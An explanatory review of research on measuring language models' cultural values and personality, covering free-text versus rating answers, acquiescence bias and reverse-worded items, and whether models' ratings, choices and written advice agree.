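People can find it hard to classify free-text answers too. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, asked models about government actions such as fitting disaster victims in shelters with tracking wristbands. Models either rated each action from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse) or wrote a paragraph, which GPT-4.1 scored on the same scale. When two people scored 100 of the paragraphs, they gave the same score only 56% of the time, though their scores were within one point of each other 95% of the time. They agreed exactly on only 18% of GPT-4o's paragraphs.

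A one-point uncertainty matters a lot for exact matches but much less for broad comparisons. It also limits what a small difference between a model's rating and its paragraph can show. But some models showed large differences. Llama 3.3 70B's ratings and paragraphs matched poorly in every language, while those of two large Qwen models matched well.

Samway and colleagues also compared 11 models with four graduate students on 20 of the scenarios. No model differed significantly from the students when it gave ratings, but nine did when they wrote paragraphs. In most cases the paragraphs were more favourable to restricting rights than the students were. This result contrasts with the one Kabir and colleagues reported.

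Counting significant differences, none in the ratings and nine in the paragraphs, exaggerates the effect. Mistral Medium 3's distance from the students was 0.39 points in its ratings, which was not significant, and 0.28 points in its paragraphs, which was. On average, the models' distance from the students rose from 0.22 to 0.44 points, a real but modest increase on a five-point scale. There were only four students, and their average ratings ranged from 2.10 to 3.60, so it is hard to say how far the models were from people in general.

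The students gave ratings, as did the people in the surveys that Kabir and colleagues used, so neither study compares a model's free text with free text from people. People might also sound more or less favourable in a paragraph than on a scale.

### Reasoning first and asking repeatedly

A model can also write freely before it picks an option. Libovický compared asking models for a number directly with asking them to write a step-by-step justification first. For both methods, he compared greedy decoding, which gives one fixed answer, with repeated sampling. The table shows the average squared difference from American answers in English, so lower numbers are closer.

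| Model | Direct, greedy | Direct, sampled | Reasoned, greedy | Reasoned, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

Repeated sampling brought the models closer to the Americans in all eight comparisons. With sampling, written reasoning brought three models closer but doubled EuroLLM's distance, and with greedy decoding it moved Mistral and Qwen much farther away. Libovický recommends written reasoning together with sampling, partly because that is closer to how people use chatbots.

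A model's average answer can be closer to a country's without reflecting more similar values. Random answers average near the middle of the scale, and matching averages can hide wrong relations between answers. Suppose half of a country's people are religious, and these same people oppose divorce while everyone else accepts it. A model that gave the religious answer in half of its runs and independently opposed divorce in half would match both averages but miss the link between religion and divorce.

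Libovický's measure, which compares correlations across a model's repeated runs with those across people, can detect this. By that measure, Mistral was further from the Americans than any two of the six countries were from each other. When Mistral reasoned before answering, its averages moved closer to the Americans', but the distance between its correlations and theirs grew from 1.17 to 1.62. Qwen improved on both measures, and its correlation distance fell from 2.13 to 1.25. So a model's correlations can get better or worse when its averages improve.

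Most of the models' answers were more strongly correlated than people's, which Libovický interprets as overly rigid patterns of opinion. The procedure may have contributed to the stronger correlations, because each model answered the whole questionnaire in a single conversation, where earlier answers could influence later ones. A conservative answer early in one run might have led to more conservative answers, and a liberal answer early in another run might have led to more liberal ones. Combining such runs would make the answers look closely linked.

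### Why the results differ

Model size explains part of the disagreement. Shen and colleagues found that larger models were more consistent however the answers were extracted. Having a model write out its choice was not reliably better than reading the first token's probability. Moore and colleagues left out small models that couldn't handle multiple choice, whereas all four of Libovický's models had 9 billion parameters or fewer. But size can't explain why the two main studies disagree, because both tested GPT-4o. It was fairly consistent in one, but in the other its exact matches for Bangladesh halved when the options were reversed.

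Much of the difference comes from the scoring, which can make the same two replies look stable or unstable. Moore and colleagues compared a model's answers with each other, while Kabir and colleagues compared them with people's. Suppose a model rates abortion 8 out of 10, then writes a paragraph that a classifier scores as 6. Moore and colleagues would see support both times and record little change. If the survey answer for the country is 6, Kabir and colleagues would record an exact match for the paragraph but not for the rating, a gain of 10 points out of 100. With partial credit, the gain would be about 2 points.

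The choice of questions also affects the results. Three of the ten World Values Survey questions that Kabir and colleagues used are about God, abortion and homosexuality, so changed answers or classification errors on these topics greatly affect the total. Moore and colleagues averaged over dozens of topics, including many on which almost any model would give the same answer every time.

Finally, Moore and colleagues put questions to models directly, while Kabir and colleagues had them answer as a particular person. If GPT-4o portrays a man from Dhaka differently when the answer options are reversed, that is a serious problem for anyone who wants it to represent people there, but much weaker evidence about whether GPT-4o has a stance of its own.

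## Items worded in the opposite direction

The models that Moore and colleagues tested tended to say "yes" whatever the question. People have a similar tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, which survey researchers call *acquiescence*. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate of about 10% for the size of this effect in people.

The usual remedy is to word some items in the opposite direction. A questionnaire on neuroticism (a tendency to worry and get upset) might include both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". An anxious person will agree with the first and reject the second, while someone who agrees with both may just tend to agree with any statement. Counterbalancing the order of the answer options doesn't correct for this tendency, because a model that tends to choose the word "agree" can pick it wherever it appears.

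Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used reverse-worded items to find out why models' questionnaire scores differ. They tested personality and risk preference, so their figures can't be applied directly to cultural values. Their method also works for cultural values, though, and the problem it exposes in questionnaires whose items are all worded in the same direction applies there too.

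### Separating a trait from a habit

Agreeing with a *forward* item indicates more of the trait, and agreeing with a *reversed* item indicates less. Meyer and colleagues assume that every answer has four parts:

answer = midpoint + keying × (trait − midpoint) + bias + noise

In symbols, the answer of respondent $i$ to item $j$ is

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ the respondent's trait, $b_i$ the bias and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ the noise. The keying $k_j$ is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reversed one. A strong trait therefore raises answers to forward items and lowers answers to reversed ones, while a bias moves both in the same direction. If $R_f$ and $R_r$ are a respondent's average answers to the two kinds of item, the estimates are

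$$\hat\theta = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(R_f - R_r) \qquad \hat b = \tfrac{1}{2}(R_f + R_r) - m$$

If a model answers 4 on every item of a five-point scale, its trait score would be fairly high, at 4, based on the forward items alone. It would be fairly low, at 2, based on the reversed items alone, because agreeing with them counts against the trait and a 4 is therefore scored as a 2. Combining both sets gives a trait score of $3 + \frac{1}{2}(4-4) = 3$, the midpoint of the scale, and a bias of $\frac{1}{2}(4+4) - 3 = +1$.

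As with scores near the centre of the Political Compass, a midpoint trait can also come from guessing.

### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues' main test was a 300-item personality inventory covering five traits, with 40% to 60% of each trait's items reversed. They gave it to 46 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and ten commercial models, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4. They set the temperature to 0, presented each item in a new conversation, and compared the results with the answers of 20,993 people.

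For each trait, they correlated respondents' average scores on the forward items with their average scores on the reversed items. The correlation is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait, because those who score high on forward items score low on reversed ones. It is positive if respondents differ mainly in how readily they agree.

| Trait | People | All 56 models | 51 models that varied their answers |
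|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | +0.73 | +0.63 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | +0.64 | +0.57 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | +0.81 | +0.74 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | +0.61 | +0.55 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | +0.68 | +0.59 |

The last column leaves out five models that gave the same number for all 300 items. Under the response model, a correlation of $\rho$ converts into the share of variation between respondents that comes from bias:

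$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2+\sigma_b^2} = \frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

This gives 81–90% for the models and 9–16% for people. Without the five constant models, the models' share is still roughly 78–87%.

Language models often mishandle words like "not", and many reversed items contain one. But when Meyer and colleagues kept only the reversed items without a negation, no correlation changed by more than 0.08.

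### Repeatable answers that reveal no trait

Researchers often judge a questionnaire by its internal consistency, meaning how closely the answers to different items rise and fall together across respondents. The standard measure is Cronbach's alpha. For $k$ items with an average correlation of $\bar r$,

$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar r}{1+(k-1)\bar r}$$

With ten items and an average correlation of 0.61, alpha is 0.94, which most psychologists would call excellent.

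Meyer and colleagues added 24 instruments on risk preference, for a total of 29. Some were scales and others were tasks, such as choosing between lotteries. A task item counts as reversed when the risky choice is option A instead of option B. Instruments with a larger share of reversed items had lower average correlations between their items, and this relationship was stronger in models (r = −0.95) than in people (r = −0.41). On instruments with few or no reversed items, the models' answers correlated at 0.61 on average, and alpha ran from 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was about zero, and one task had an alpha of −0.52.

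A bias produces this pattern because researchers flip the answers to reversed items before calculating alpha, so a model that agrees with everything scores high on the forward items and low on the flipped ones. If all the items are forward, differences in bias make every pair rise and fall together. If half are reversed, pairs worded in the same direction correlate positively and pairs worded in opposite directions correlate negatively, and these correlations roughly cancel. The −0.95 is therefore largely what we'd expect when bias dominates, but it extends the finding from personality to risk.

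The five models that gave one number throughout gave perfectly repeatable answers that didn't depend on the questions. The other models' biases were also fairly stable in direction and size, especially within one questionnaire. A researcher who gave such a model a scale with all its items worded in the same direction every week would find the same profile each time and could easily mistake it for a trait.

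### A trait that every model shares

Like Nguyen and Ahmad's noise-to-signal ratio, the variance shares depend on how much models differ from one another, so they would not detect a trait that all models shared. If every model scored about 4.2 on a trait, with a standard deviation of 0.1 between models, and their biases had a standard deviation of 0.3, bias would still account for 90% of the variation (0.09 out of 0.10). This limits what the result implies for culture, where the main finding is that most models lean the same way. In the personality data, however, the models' estimated traits clustered near the midpoint, so there was no strong shared trait for the variance shares to miss.

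Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) did find a shared leaning among newer models. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, they asked eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive (purposeful rather than mechanical). On average, the models scored lower than a sample of 5,171 people on all four scales. The models' scores barely varied between repetitions, and scores from paraphrased items correlated at 0.99 with scores from the original items.

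Seven of the 18 items are reversed, but they are spread unevenly across the scales. Three of the six items on the "safe" scale are reversed, so a uniform habit of disagreeing would cancel out and can't explain why models rate the world as less safe than people do. This shows that a leaning can persist when the wording is balanced. Only one of the five items on the "alive" scale is reversed, so some of the gap between models and people, which was largest on this scale, could come from disagreeing with statements in general. The items measure beliefs about the world, and the human sample was mostly American, so the results don't show where the models fall among different cultures.

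Models can also have individual tendencies that aren't biases. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open models rate over 100,000 words on qualities such as pleasantness, humour and association with men or women. They split the variation in ratings into agreement between models about a word, each model's general bias, each model's deviations on specific words, and noise. On average, agreement accounted for 32.1% of the variation and word-specific deviations for 16.9%. A model's unusual ratings on one quality helped predict its unusual ratings on others.

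So the models differ in more than how they use a scale. But agreeing that a word is pleasant may only require knowing what it means. Ratings of morality, the quality closest to values, also contained substantial bias, possibly because only that question asked the models how far they agreed with a statement.

### Larger and newer models

Larger size alone did little to reduce bias in the personality test. Among the 46 open models, the correlation between the number of parameters (on a log scale) and the size of the bias ranged from −0.14 to −0.25 across the five traits, and none was statistically significant. The commercial models were less biased than the open ones, significantly so on agreeableness and neuroticism. Their bias was about the same as the typical person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness but about twice as large on openness and extraversion.

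Across the instruments with reversed items, the average bias was 0.23 for commercial models and 0.48 for open ones. Meyer and colleagues compare these figures with 0.09 for the average person, which makes people look less biased than they are. Averaging over thousands of people removes noise, but it also cancels the biases of those who agree too much against the biases of those who disagree too much. Comparing the best models with a typical individual seems fairer.

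*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which tests models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro as stand-ins for survey respondents, measures acquiescence by averaging forward and reversed answers without reverse-scoring either. A follow-up, *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), reports that the median generative model differed from people by 0.21 human standard deviations on this index. The difference is small, but biases in opposite directions would also produce a small median, and Meyer and colleagues found biases in both directions. All the models in the follow-up also distinguished forward from reversed wording less sharply than people did. One specialised model, Microsoft-Decision-1, answered most negated statements as if they were positive.

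### One dimension behind 45 questionnaires

Factors other than a bias towards one end of the scale can also distort many scores at once. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires, including ones on Schwartz's values, moral foundations, and individualism and collectivism. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model and looked for common patterns. A single dimension explained 47.1% of the variation in these scores, and the next explained 12.0%.

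The researchers think this dimension partly reflects how readily a model claims to have experiences. Models at one end agreed more with items about feeling overwhelmed or confused. The models disagreed with each other much less when they were all told to answer as a typical human. A score built from the items where disagreement fell the most had a correlation of 0.86 with the dimension, although both came from the same answers.

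Three psychology students rated 289 of the items on six properties. Socially desirable items, those that would make a person look good, also tended to correlate negatively with the dimension. The ratings of all six properties explained only 22.1% of the variation in these correlations.

Acquiescence may explain part of the remainder. Seven of the ten items with the strongest negative correlations come from one questionnaire, the BIS/BAS scales, and include "How I dress is important to me". In the questionnaire's standard form, 1 means "very true for me" and 4 means "very false for me". Unless the researchers reversed those answers, the negative correlations mean that models that scored high on the dimension also agreed with these items. Acquiescence can't explain all of the remainder, since the same models tended to reject an item about staying calm when things go wrong.

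Some of the affected items are about values. Models' answers to "I seek out pleasure in life", from the Schwartz questionnaire, varied about 16 times as much when they answered without a role as when they answered as a typical human. For "I value my creativity and individuality" the ratio was 13. One model may score higher than another on hedonism or self-direction because it is more willing to say that it has experiences. Reversed items wouldn't fix this, because a model that denies having experiences could answer both versions consistently. A question about whether divorce is justifiable avoids the problem because it doesn't ask the model to describe itself.

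### Opposite questions about law and morals

Braun tested five models for acquiescence on legal texts, using pairs of questions such as "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" Braun concludes that in English the models lean towards "no", mainly because they rejected the first option more often in yes-or-no questions than when they chose between two named options.

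Anyone who says "yes" to one of the two opposite questions should say "no" to the other, so an unbiased model would say "yes" exactly half the time across both. By Braun's counts, GPT-4o said "yes" 49% of the time and the other four models 60% to 65%. Four of the five leaned towards "yes" by this measure, though a model that misread "disagree" as "agree" would produce the same result.

In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas, such as whether a hospital should override a patient's refusal of treatment, and asked whether they agreed or disagreed with "They should" and "They should not". The four smallest open models agreed with 24% of the "should" versions and disagreed with 77% of the "should not" versions. The study counts disagreement with "should not" as support for the action, so apparent support rose under the negative wording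 even though the models mostly disagreed with both versions.

The formulas from the personality test make this plain. If agreeing scores 1 and disagreeing 0, the forward average is 0.24, the reversed average is 0.23 and the midpoint is 0.5. The estimated leaning is 0.505, almost exactly neutral, and the bias is −0.265, a strong habit of disagreeing. (These are averages over 14 dilemmas, so opposite leanings on individual dilemmas could have cancelled out.)

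Rejecting both versions can be reasonable, since someone may think an action is permissible but not required. However, human coders found only one explicit judgement of this kind in 198 responses. They also found that the agree-or-disagree scoring overstated real support by 38%. Commercial models were mostly steadier, and turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 cut its sensitivity to the wording by 57%.

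### Value questionnaires

Many value questionnaires don't balance their items with ones worded in the opposite direction. The revised Portrait Values Questionnaire, for example, has 57 items worded like "It is important to him/her to have a good time" (*Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, 2025). A model that rates every portrait as very like itself will appear to hold every value strongly.

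Schwartz's solution is to subtract a respondent's average rating across all items from the score for each value, as *AI and My Values* (2026) did with human participants. A model that gives every item a 5 then scores zero on every value. According to *GYROval*, the ValuePortrait test of 44 language models does the same, and Haslett and colleagues made a similar correction. The subtraction also discards information about how much the respondent cares about values overall, and it doesn't correct for a habit that affects only some items.

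Some value questionnaires include pairs of oppositely worded items. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) describes a procedure in which respondents must repeat a questionnaire if their answers to such pairs point in the same direction. The Inglehart–Welzel map has a partial safeguard, because a 10 on the importance of God counts as traditional while a 10 on the justifiability of abortion counts as secular. If a model always chose 10, these two answers would move its score in opposite directions on the traditional–secular axis. The other axis, where models lean most consistently, has no ten-point item to offset the homosexuality question.

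It is hard to write items that are true opposites. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), for example, pairs a statement about giving more context than the user asked for with a reversed one about matching the length of a reply to the complexity of the question. A wordy model could agree with both without contradicting itself. Writing opposites is even harder for values, because a person can think both tradition and independence are important.

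Another way to avoid acquiescence is to offer opposing positions as options, which leaves no single statement to agree with. Lopez-Sola and colleagues did this in a second survey of 42 questions, reshuffling the options each time. One question asked whether the individual or the community should generally come first when their interests conflict. Only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B, the two Chinese models among the eight, endorsed putting the community first. A habit of agreeing can't explain this difference, but it comes from one question and two models, and DeepSeek's choices across the whole survey differed between repetitions 21% of the time.

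## Rating, choosing and writing about the same situations

A model's tendency to agree can distort its ratings but not its choices between two actions, so its choices might reveal more about its values than its questionnaire answers do. Social scientists have long known that people's answers can differ from their choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows their distinction between *stated preferences*, which often reflect ideals or what sounds good, and *revealed preferences*, which appear in actual choices.

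If a model has a cultural stance, it should usually choose the actions it rates highly and recommend similar ones in its own words. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, tested this with 5,144 situations from four existing collections, ranging from family problems to decisions about AI systems. Each situation came with two or five ready-made responses, and the models did three tasks:

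- **Rating.** The model saw one response at a time and rated how similar it was to its own thoughts, on six levels from "not like me at all" to "very much like me".
- **Choosing.** The model saw two responses and picked the one closer to what it would do or endorse. The researchers asked about each pair in both orders.
- **Writing.** The model saw only the situation and wrote a short free-text answer about what should be done and why.

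They ran 35 configurations of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), each with fixed settings and a temperature of 0. Twenty were instruction-tuned and 15 were base models.

In one situation, GLM-4.7-Flash gave its highest rating to a response about personal growth and building a support network. When it had to choose between responses, it picked a different one in all eight comparisons where that one appeared. In its free-text answer, it recommended consulting a divorce lawyer, making a plan and gathering resources to regain control.

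These results contradict each other less than they seem to. The highest rating averaged only 4.5 out of 6, between "somewhat like me" and "like me". A person could also easily think that both friends and a lawyer would help. GLM-4.7-Flash was also hard to measure, since only 53% of its replies in the choosing task were in a usable format.

### Ratings and choices

To test whether ratings predicted choices, Chetvergov and colleagues gave a model 1 point for choosing the response it had rated higher, 0 for choosing the other, and 0.5 if the ratings were tied. Choosing at random would average 0.5. Of the 17 configurations with usable data, ten met all the study's criteria for a reliable result. Their scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.86, with a median of 0.73, and the two Qwen3.6 models scored highest.

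"Ten of 17" sounds as if ratings failed to predict choices in the other seven, but that isn't what happened. All 17 had positive, statistically significant effects, and the effects were positive in all four collections. The seven must have fallen short because too many of their replies were unusable. So the evidence that ratings predict choices is better than the count suggests, at least for models that can follow the format. (Of the 18 configurations without usable data, 14 were base models.)

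The scores may also understate the agreement, because ties pull them towards 0.5. If 40% of the pairs were tied, a score of 0.73 would mean that the model chose the higher-rated response in 88% of the other pairs.

The position of the options significantly affected choices in all 18 configurations with enough data to test. Ten favoured the first option and eight the second. The model with the strongest bias picked the first option 66% of the time, but a typical configuration was about 7 percentage points away from an even split. With thousands of choices per model, even a 2-point bias is statistically significant.

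### From texts to values

Chetvergov and colleagues also asked whether a model's value profile, its ranking of Schwartz's ten values, is the same across the three tasks. A program scored every ready-made response and free-text answer for how far it supported or opposed each value. A model's rating profile came from the responses it rated highly, its choice profile from those it picked, and its writing profile from its own text.

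The median rank correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.43 between ratings and free text, and 0.50 between choices and free text. Individual models varied widely, from −0.38 to 0.95 for ratings and choices. With only ten values to rank, a single model's correlation has to reach about 0.65 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. But the correlation between choices and free text was positive in all 23 configurations that had both, so the two are probably related.

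The table shows how the values ranked on average in each task and on a 40-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which the models also answered. The number of configurations per column ranges from 14 to 34.

| Value | Questionnaire | Ratings | Choices | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Universalism | 2 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Benevolence | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
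| Hedonism | 4 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Security | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Stimulation | 6 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Achievement | 7 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Tradition | 8 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Conformity | 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Power | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

Conformity ranks second to last on the questionnaire but near the top in all three tasks. Researchers would therefore reach opposite conclusions about how much weight these models give to social expectations, depending on whether they used only the questionnaire or only the situations. The median correlation between the questionnaire and free text was 0.04.

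Some of these differences would appear even in a model with completely stable values. The rating and choice profiles are both based on comparisons between the same ready-made responses, which makes them more likely to match. The writing profile isn't based on such comparisons, so it also reflects what each situation is about. For example, a model advising someone in danger will write about safety regardless of how it ranks security in general.

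### The program that scores the text

A bigger problem is that different programs find different values in the same text. The main scoring program, ValueLlama, ranked universalism second to last in the models' free-text answers. Another program, given the same extracts of those answers, ranked it first. Chetvergov and colleagues examined some of the disagreements and found that ValueLlama had sometimes detected no values in answers about responsibility for the environment, a clear case of universalism.

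ValueLlama gave 47% of the free-text answers a score of zero on every value. Another program, FULCRA, found several values in 96% of the answers, and its top two were usually almost tied. The median correlation between ValueLlama's profiles and those from the program that ranked universalism first was 0.39, slightly lower than the 0.43 between ratings and free text. Changing the scoring program can therefore alter a model's profile about as much as changing the task.

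The three people who marked which values appeared in 200 of the answers also agreed only moderately, at 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. ValueLlama matched their majority at 0.59 on a measure where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.78 for the rival program and 0.89 for FULCRA on the 91 answers it had scored. This comparison is a little unfair to ValueLlama, which looks for support or opposition, while the majority recorded only whether a value was present. Still, the low correlations with free text depend on ValueLlama's scores, which agreed least with the annotators.

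Chetvergov and colleagues conclude that their data don't support a single value profile for each model across tasks, because no configuration had enough scored text in all four collections to meet their standard for that claim. This result isn't evidence against a common profile.

### Preferring its own answer

The study's largest effect, which doesn't depend on any scoring program, was that models preferred their own free-text answers to the ready-made responses. The researchers had each model choose between the two, again in both orders. A model scored +1 if it picked its own answer both times, −1 if it picked the ready-made response both times, and 0 if its choice changed with the order. All 17 eligible configurations favored their own answers, with a median score of 0.79 and a range of 0.51 to 0.93. For example, a model would score 0.79 if it picked its own answer both times in 85% of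 comparisons, picked the ready-made response both times in 6%, and changed its choice with the order in the rest.

The same values may have shaped both the answer and the later choice. But the free-text answers also had an unfair advantage, because the models had to explain why an action was right, while many of the ready-made responses only name an action. A model might also favour text that resembles its own writing, whatever the text recommends. Offering each model another model's free-text answer, with reasons of similar length, would help to separate these explanations.

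### Cover letters

Khan and colleagues studied values in a hiring decision. They took cover letters from the technology sector and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in two opposite tones, such as individualist and collectivist, while keeping the content and length the same. They made 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions and asked the five models from their survey experiment to judge them. They then changed the way they asked for the judgement in four ways. The table shows the smallest and largest effect of each change.

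| What changed | Smallest effect | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two letters or rating each separately | 0.025 (power distance) | 0.168 (indulgence) |
| Four, five or six points on the scale | 0.031 (masculinity) | 0.088 (indulgence) |
| Role: hiring manager, job applicant or career coach | 0.064 (indulgence) | 0.367 (long-term orientation) |
| Giving reasons or only a rating | 0.015 (power distance) | 0.770 (long-term orientation) |

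Asking for reasons produced both the largest and the smallest effects. If the ratings run from −1 to 1, as they do in the comparison of joint and separate judgements, one step on a five-point scale is 0.5, so a shift of 0.770 is at least a step and a half.

However, the exact effect sizes are uncertain for the changes with two conditions, because the formula weights each condition's average by its share of the ratings, as in the survey experiment. If both conditions averaged 0.6 but one supplied 70% of the ratings, the formula would give an effect of 0.24 instead of zero. Unequal groups or differences in noise could explain why asking for reasons had a non-significant effect of 0.298 on uncertainty avoidance but a highly significant effect of 0.283 on masculinity.

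Khan and colleagues treat all four changes as irrelevant to the models' cultural preferences. That is doubtful for at least three of them.

The hiring manager works for "an organization focused on improvement and progress", a description the other two roles lack. A manager there could reasonably prefer applicants who plan ahead and tolerate uncertainty, and those are the two dimensions on which the role mattered most.

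The scales also attach different numbers to the same words. "Very likely" is the highest answer on the four-point scale but the second highest on the six-point one, so when both scales are converted to run from 0 to 1, it counts as 1.0 on the first and 0.8 on the second. A model that always answered "very likely" would therefore appear to have changed its answer.

Rating letters separately is a different task from comparing them. Two good letters may both deserve a 5, although a reader who sees them side by side may like one slightly more. Khan and colleagues point out that people's judgements also differ between the two formats.

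Asking for reasons is the change that comes closest to preserving meaning, and it had the largest effect. But the prompt's instructions put the reasons before the rating, while its template put the rating first. A model that followed the template would have written its reasons too late for them to affect the rating.

The preferences may also reflect the quality of the letters. Employers usually want applicants who intend to stay, so a letter in a short-term tone may be a worse cover letter. If a model prefers the long-term version for that reason, its preference is weak evidence of how it would weigh the future against the present elsewhere.

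### Advice for people on Reddit

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, compared answers to a value questionnaire with decisions about real problems. They collected 3,000 Reddit posts describing dilemmas and had GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 write an action for each of Schwartz's ten values. They arranged these actions into a dataset of 15,000 four-option questions called VALACT-15K. Ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered these questions and the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire. Forty-seven Americans also answered the questionnaire and just over a hundred scenario questions each.

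The models' decisions were almost identical, with a correlation of at least 0.99 between any two models in how often they chose each value. But the correlation between questionnaire scores and decisions was only 0.32 for models. It was 0.41 for people, so people also show a gap between stated values and decisions.

Huang and colleagues also tested five wordings of each task. The coefficient of variation of the results, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, was 9.3% for the questionnaire and 2.5% for the decisions. They take this as evidence that decisions are much more stable.

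This comparison is much weaker than it looks, because the two figures average over very different numbers of answers. Each value appears as an option in 6,000 of the 15,000 questions. A model that picked one of the four options at random would choose each value about 1,500 times, with a coefficient of variation of

$$\frac{\sqrt{6000 \times 0.25 \times 0.75}}{1500} \approx 2.2\%$$

The questionnaire has about four items per value, and the researchers ran each wording ten times, which gives about 40 ratings. Random ratings from 1 to 6 have a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1.71, so their coefficient of variation would be

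$$\frac{1.71/\sqrt{40}}{3.5} \approx 7.7\%$$

Pure guessing would therefore produce nearly the same contrast, 7.7% against 2.2%. The models clearly weren't guessing, because their decisions matched each other too closely. But changes can cancel out in the totals, so the figures don't show that an individual decision is steadier than an individual questionnaire answer.

The wordings also varied more for the questionnaire than for the scenarios. One version of the questionnaire asked about the model's "personality", another asked about its reasoning patterns, and a third told it to answer as if it were an individual reflecting on its internal state. "Somewhat aligned" was worth 3 points in one version and 4 in another. The five scenario prompts barely differed, and nearly all asked for the "most appropriate" action or response.

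That phrase affects what the decisions measure. In one post, a mother is upset that her ex-partner didn't consult her before planning to take their three-year-old to his new girlfriend's house, where there will be a bouncy castle. The options include insisting on her rights as a parent, proposing a meeting to clarify their agreement, focusing on how much fun the child will have, and reminding her ex-partner of family traditions. Most people would probably suggest the meeting, whatever they think of tradition or pleasure. Models may agree on decisions like this because they have learned the same ideas about good advice.

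People seem to share those ideas. Their average decisions correlated at 0.99 with the models', although individuals differed greatly from each other, with correlations between −0.79 and 0.98. Some of that variation was noise, because each person answered so few questions. When participants saw the same scenario twice with the options reordered, they gave the same answer only 69% of the time.

### Questions that give away what they measure

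A model can answer a questionnaire consistently if it recognises what each item is about. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, argue that this explains much of the apparent stability of models' values. They gave eight open-weight models two versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire and compared the results with the probabilities the models assigned to prewritten replies to real users' questions. The replies came from the ValuePortrait collection, where earlier research had linked each one to the values of the people who identified with it.

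The value rankings from the two questionnaires correlated at 0.74 on average, but their correlations with the ranking from the reply probabilities were only 0.31 and 0.28. Items meant to measure the same value also received similar scores on the longer questionnaire, where the intended value explained 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 23% expected by chance. For the reply probabilities, it explained about 4%, the same as expected by chance.

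Song and colleagues then asked the models which value or personality trait each text was about. The models scored about 0.7 on the value items and 0.8 on the personality items, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.09 on the replies. To test whether such cues cause the consistency, the researchers rewrote the items to be less obvious. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The share of variation explained by the intended trait fell from 49% to 24% on the personality questionnaire. On the value questionnaire it fell from 53% to 43%, and only five of the eight models became less consistent, so the evidence about values is suggestive at best.

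Someone who cares about tradition has to notice that an item is about tradition to answer it properly, so recognising an item's topic isn't a fault in itself. The rewritten items may also be worse measures, because a talkative person doesn't necessarily outlast everyone else in a conversation. If people also answered the rewritten items less consistently, the drop would reflect the items more than the models.

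The reply probabilities are an imperfect measure of behaviour too. A model that always gives kind advice could still assign a low probability to one particular wording of it. Longer replies also get lower probabilities, although the gap between the questionnaires and the replies remained when Song and colleagues corrected for length. The replies are weak indicators of values even in people, since a reply's intended value explained only 8% of the variation in how strongly people identified with it. But people's questionnaire answers did predict which replies they identified with, so it is reasonable to expect a model with steady values to show some agreement between the two measures.

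### Whether decisions are a better measure

Models' decisions are closer than their questionnaire answers to what they do for users, so a researcher who wants to know what advice a model will give should look at its advice. But decisions don't necessarily reveal more basic values. If they did, the values a model expresses in its decisions should differ from those in its questionnaire answers in the same way across different collections of dilemmas.

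*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared questionnaire answers with written responses to concrete conflicts in ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. From the questionnaires to the written responses, tradition rose in all ten models and universalism fell in eight, which fits the rankings that Chetvergov and colleagues found. But conformity fell in nine of the ten models, while it rose from near the bottom to near the top in Chetvergov and colleagues' study. The two studies used different models, dilemmas and scoring programs, so it's hard to say which difference caused the disagreement.

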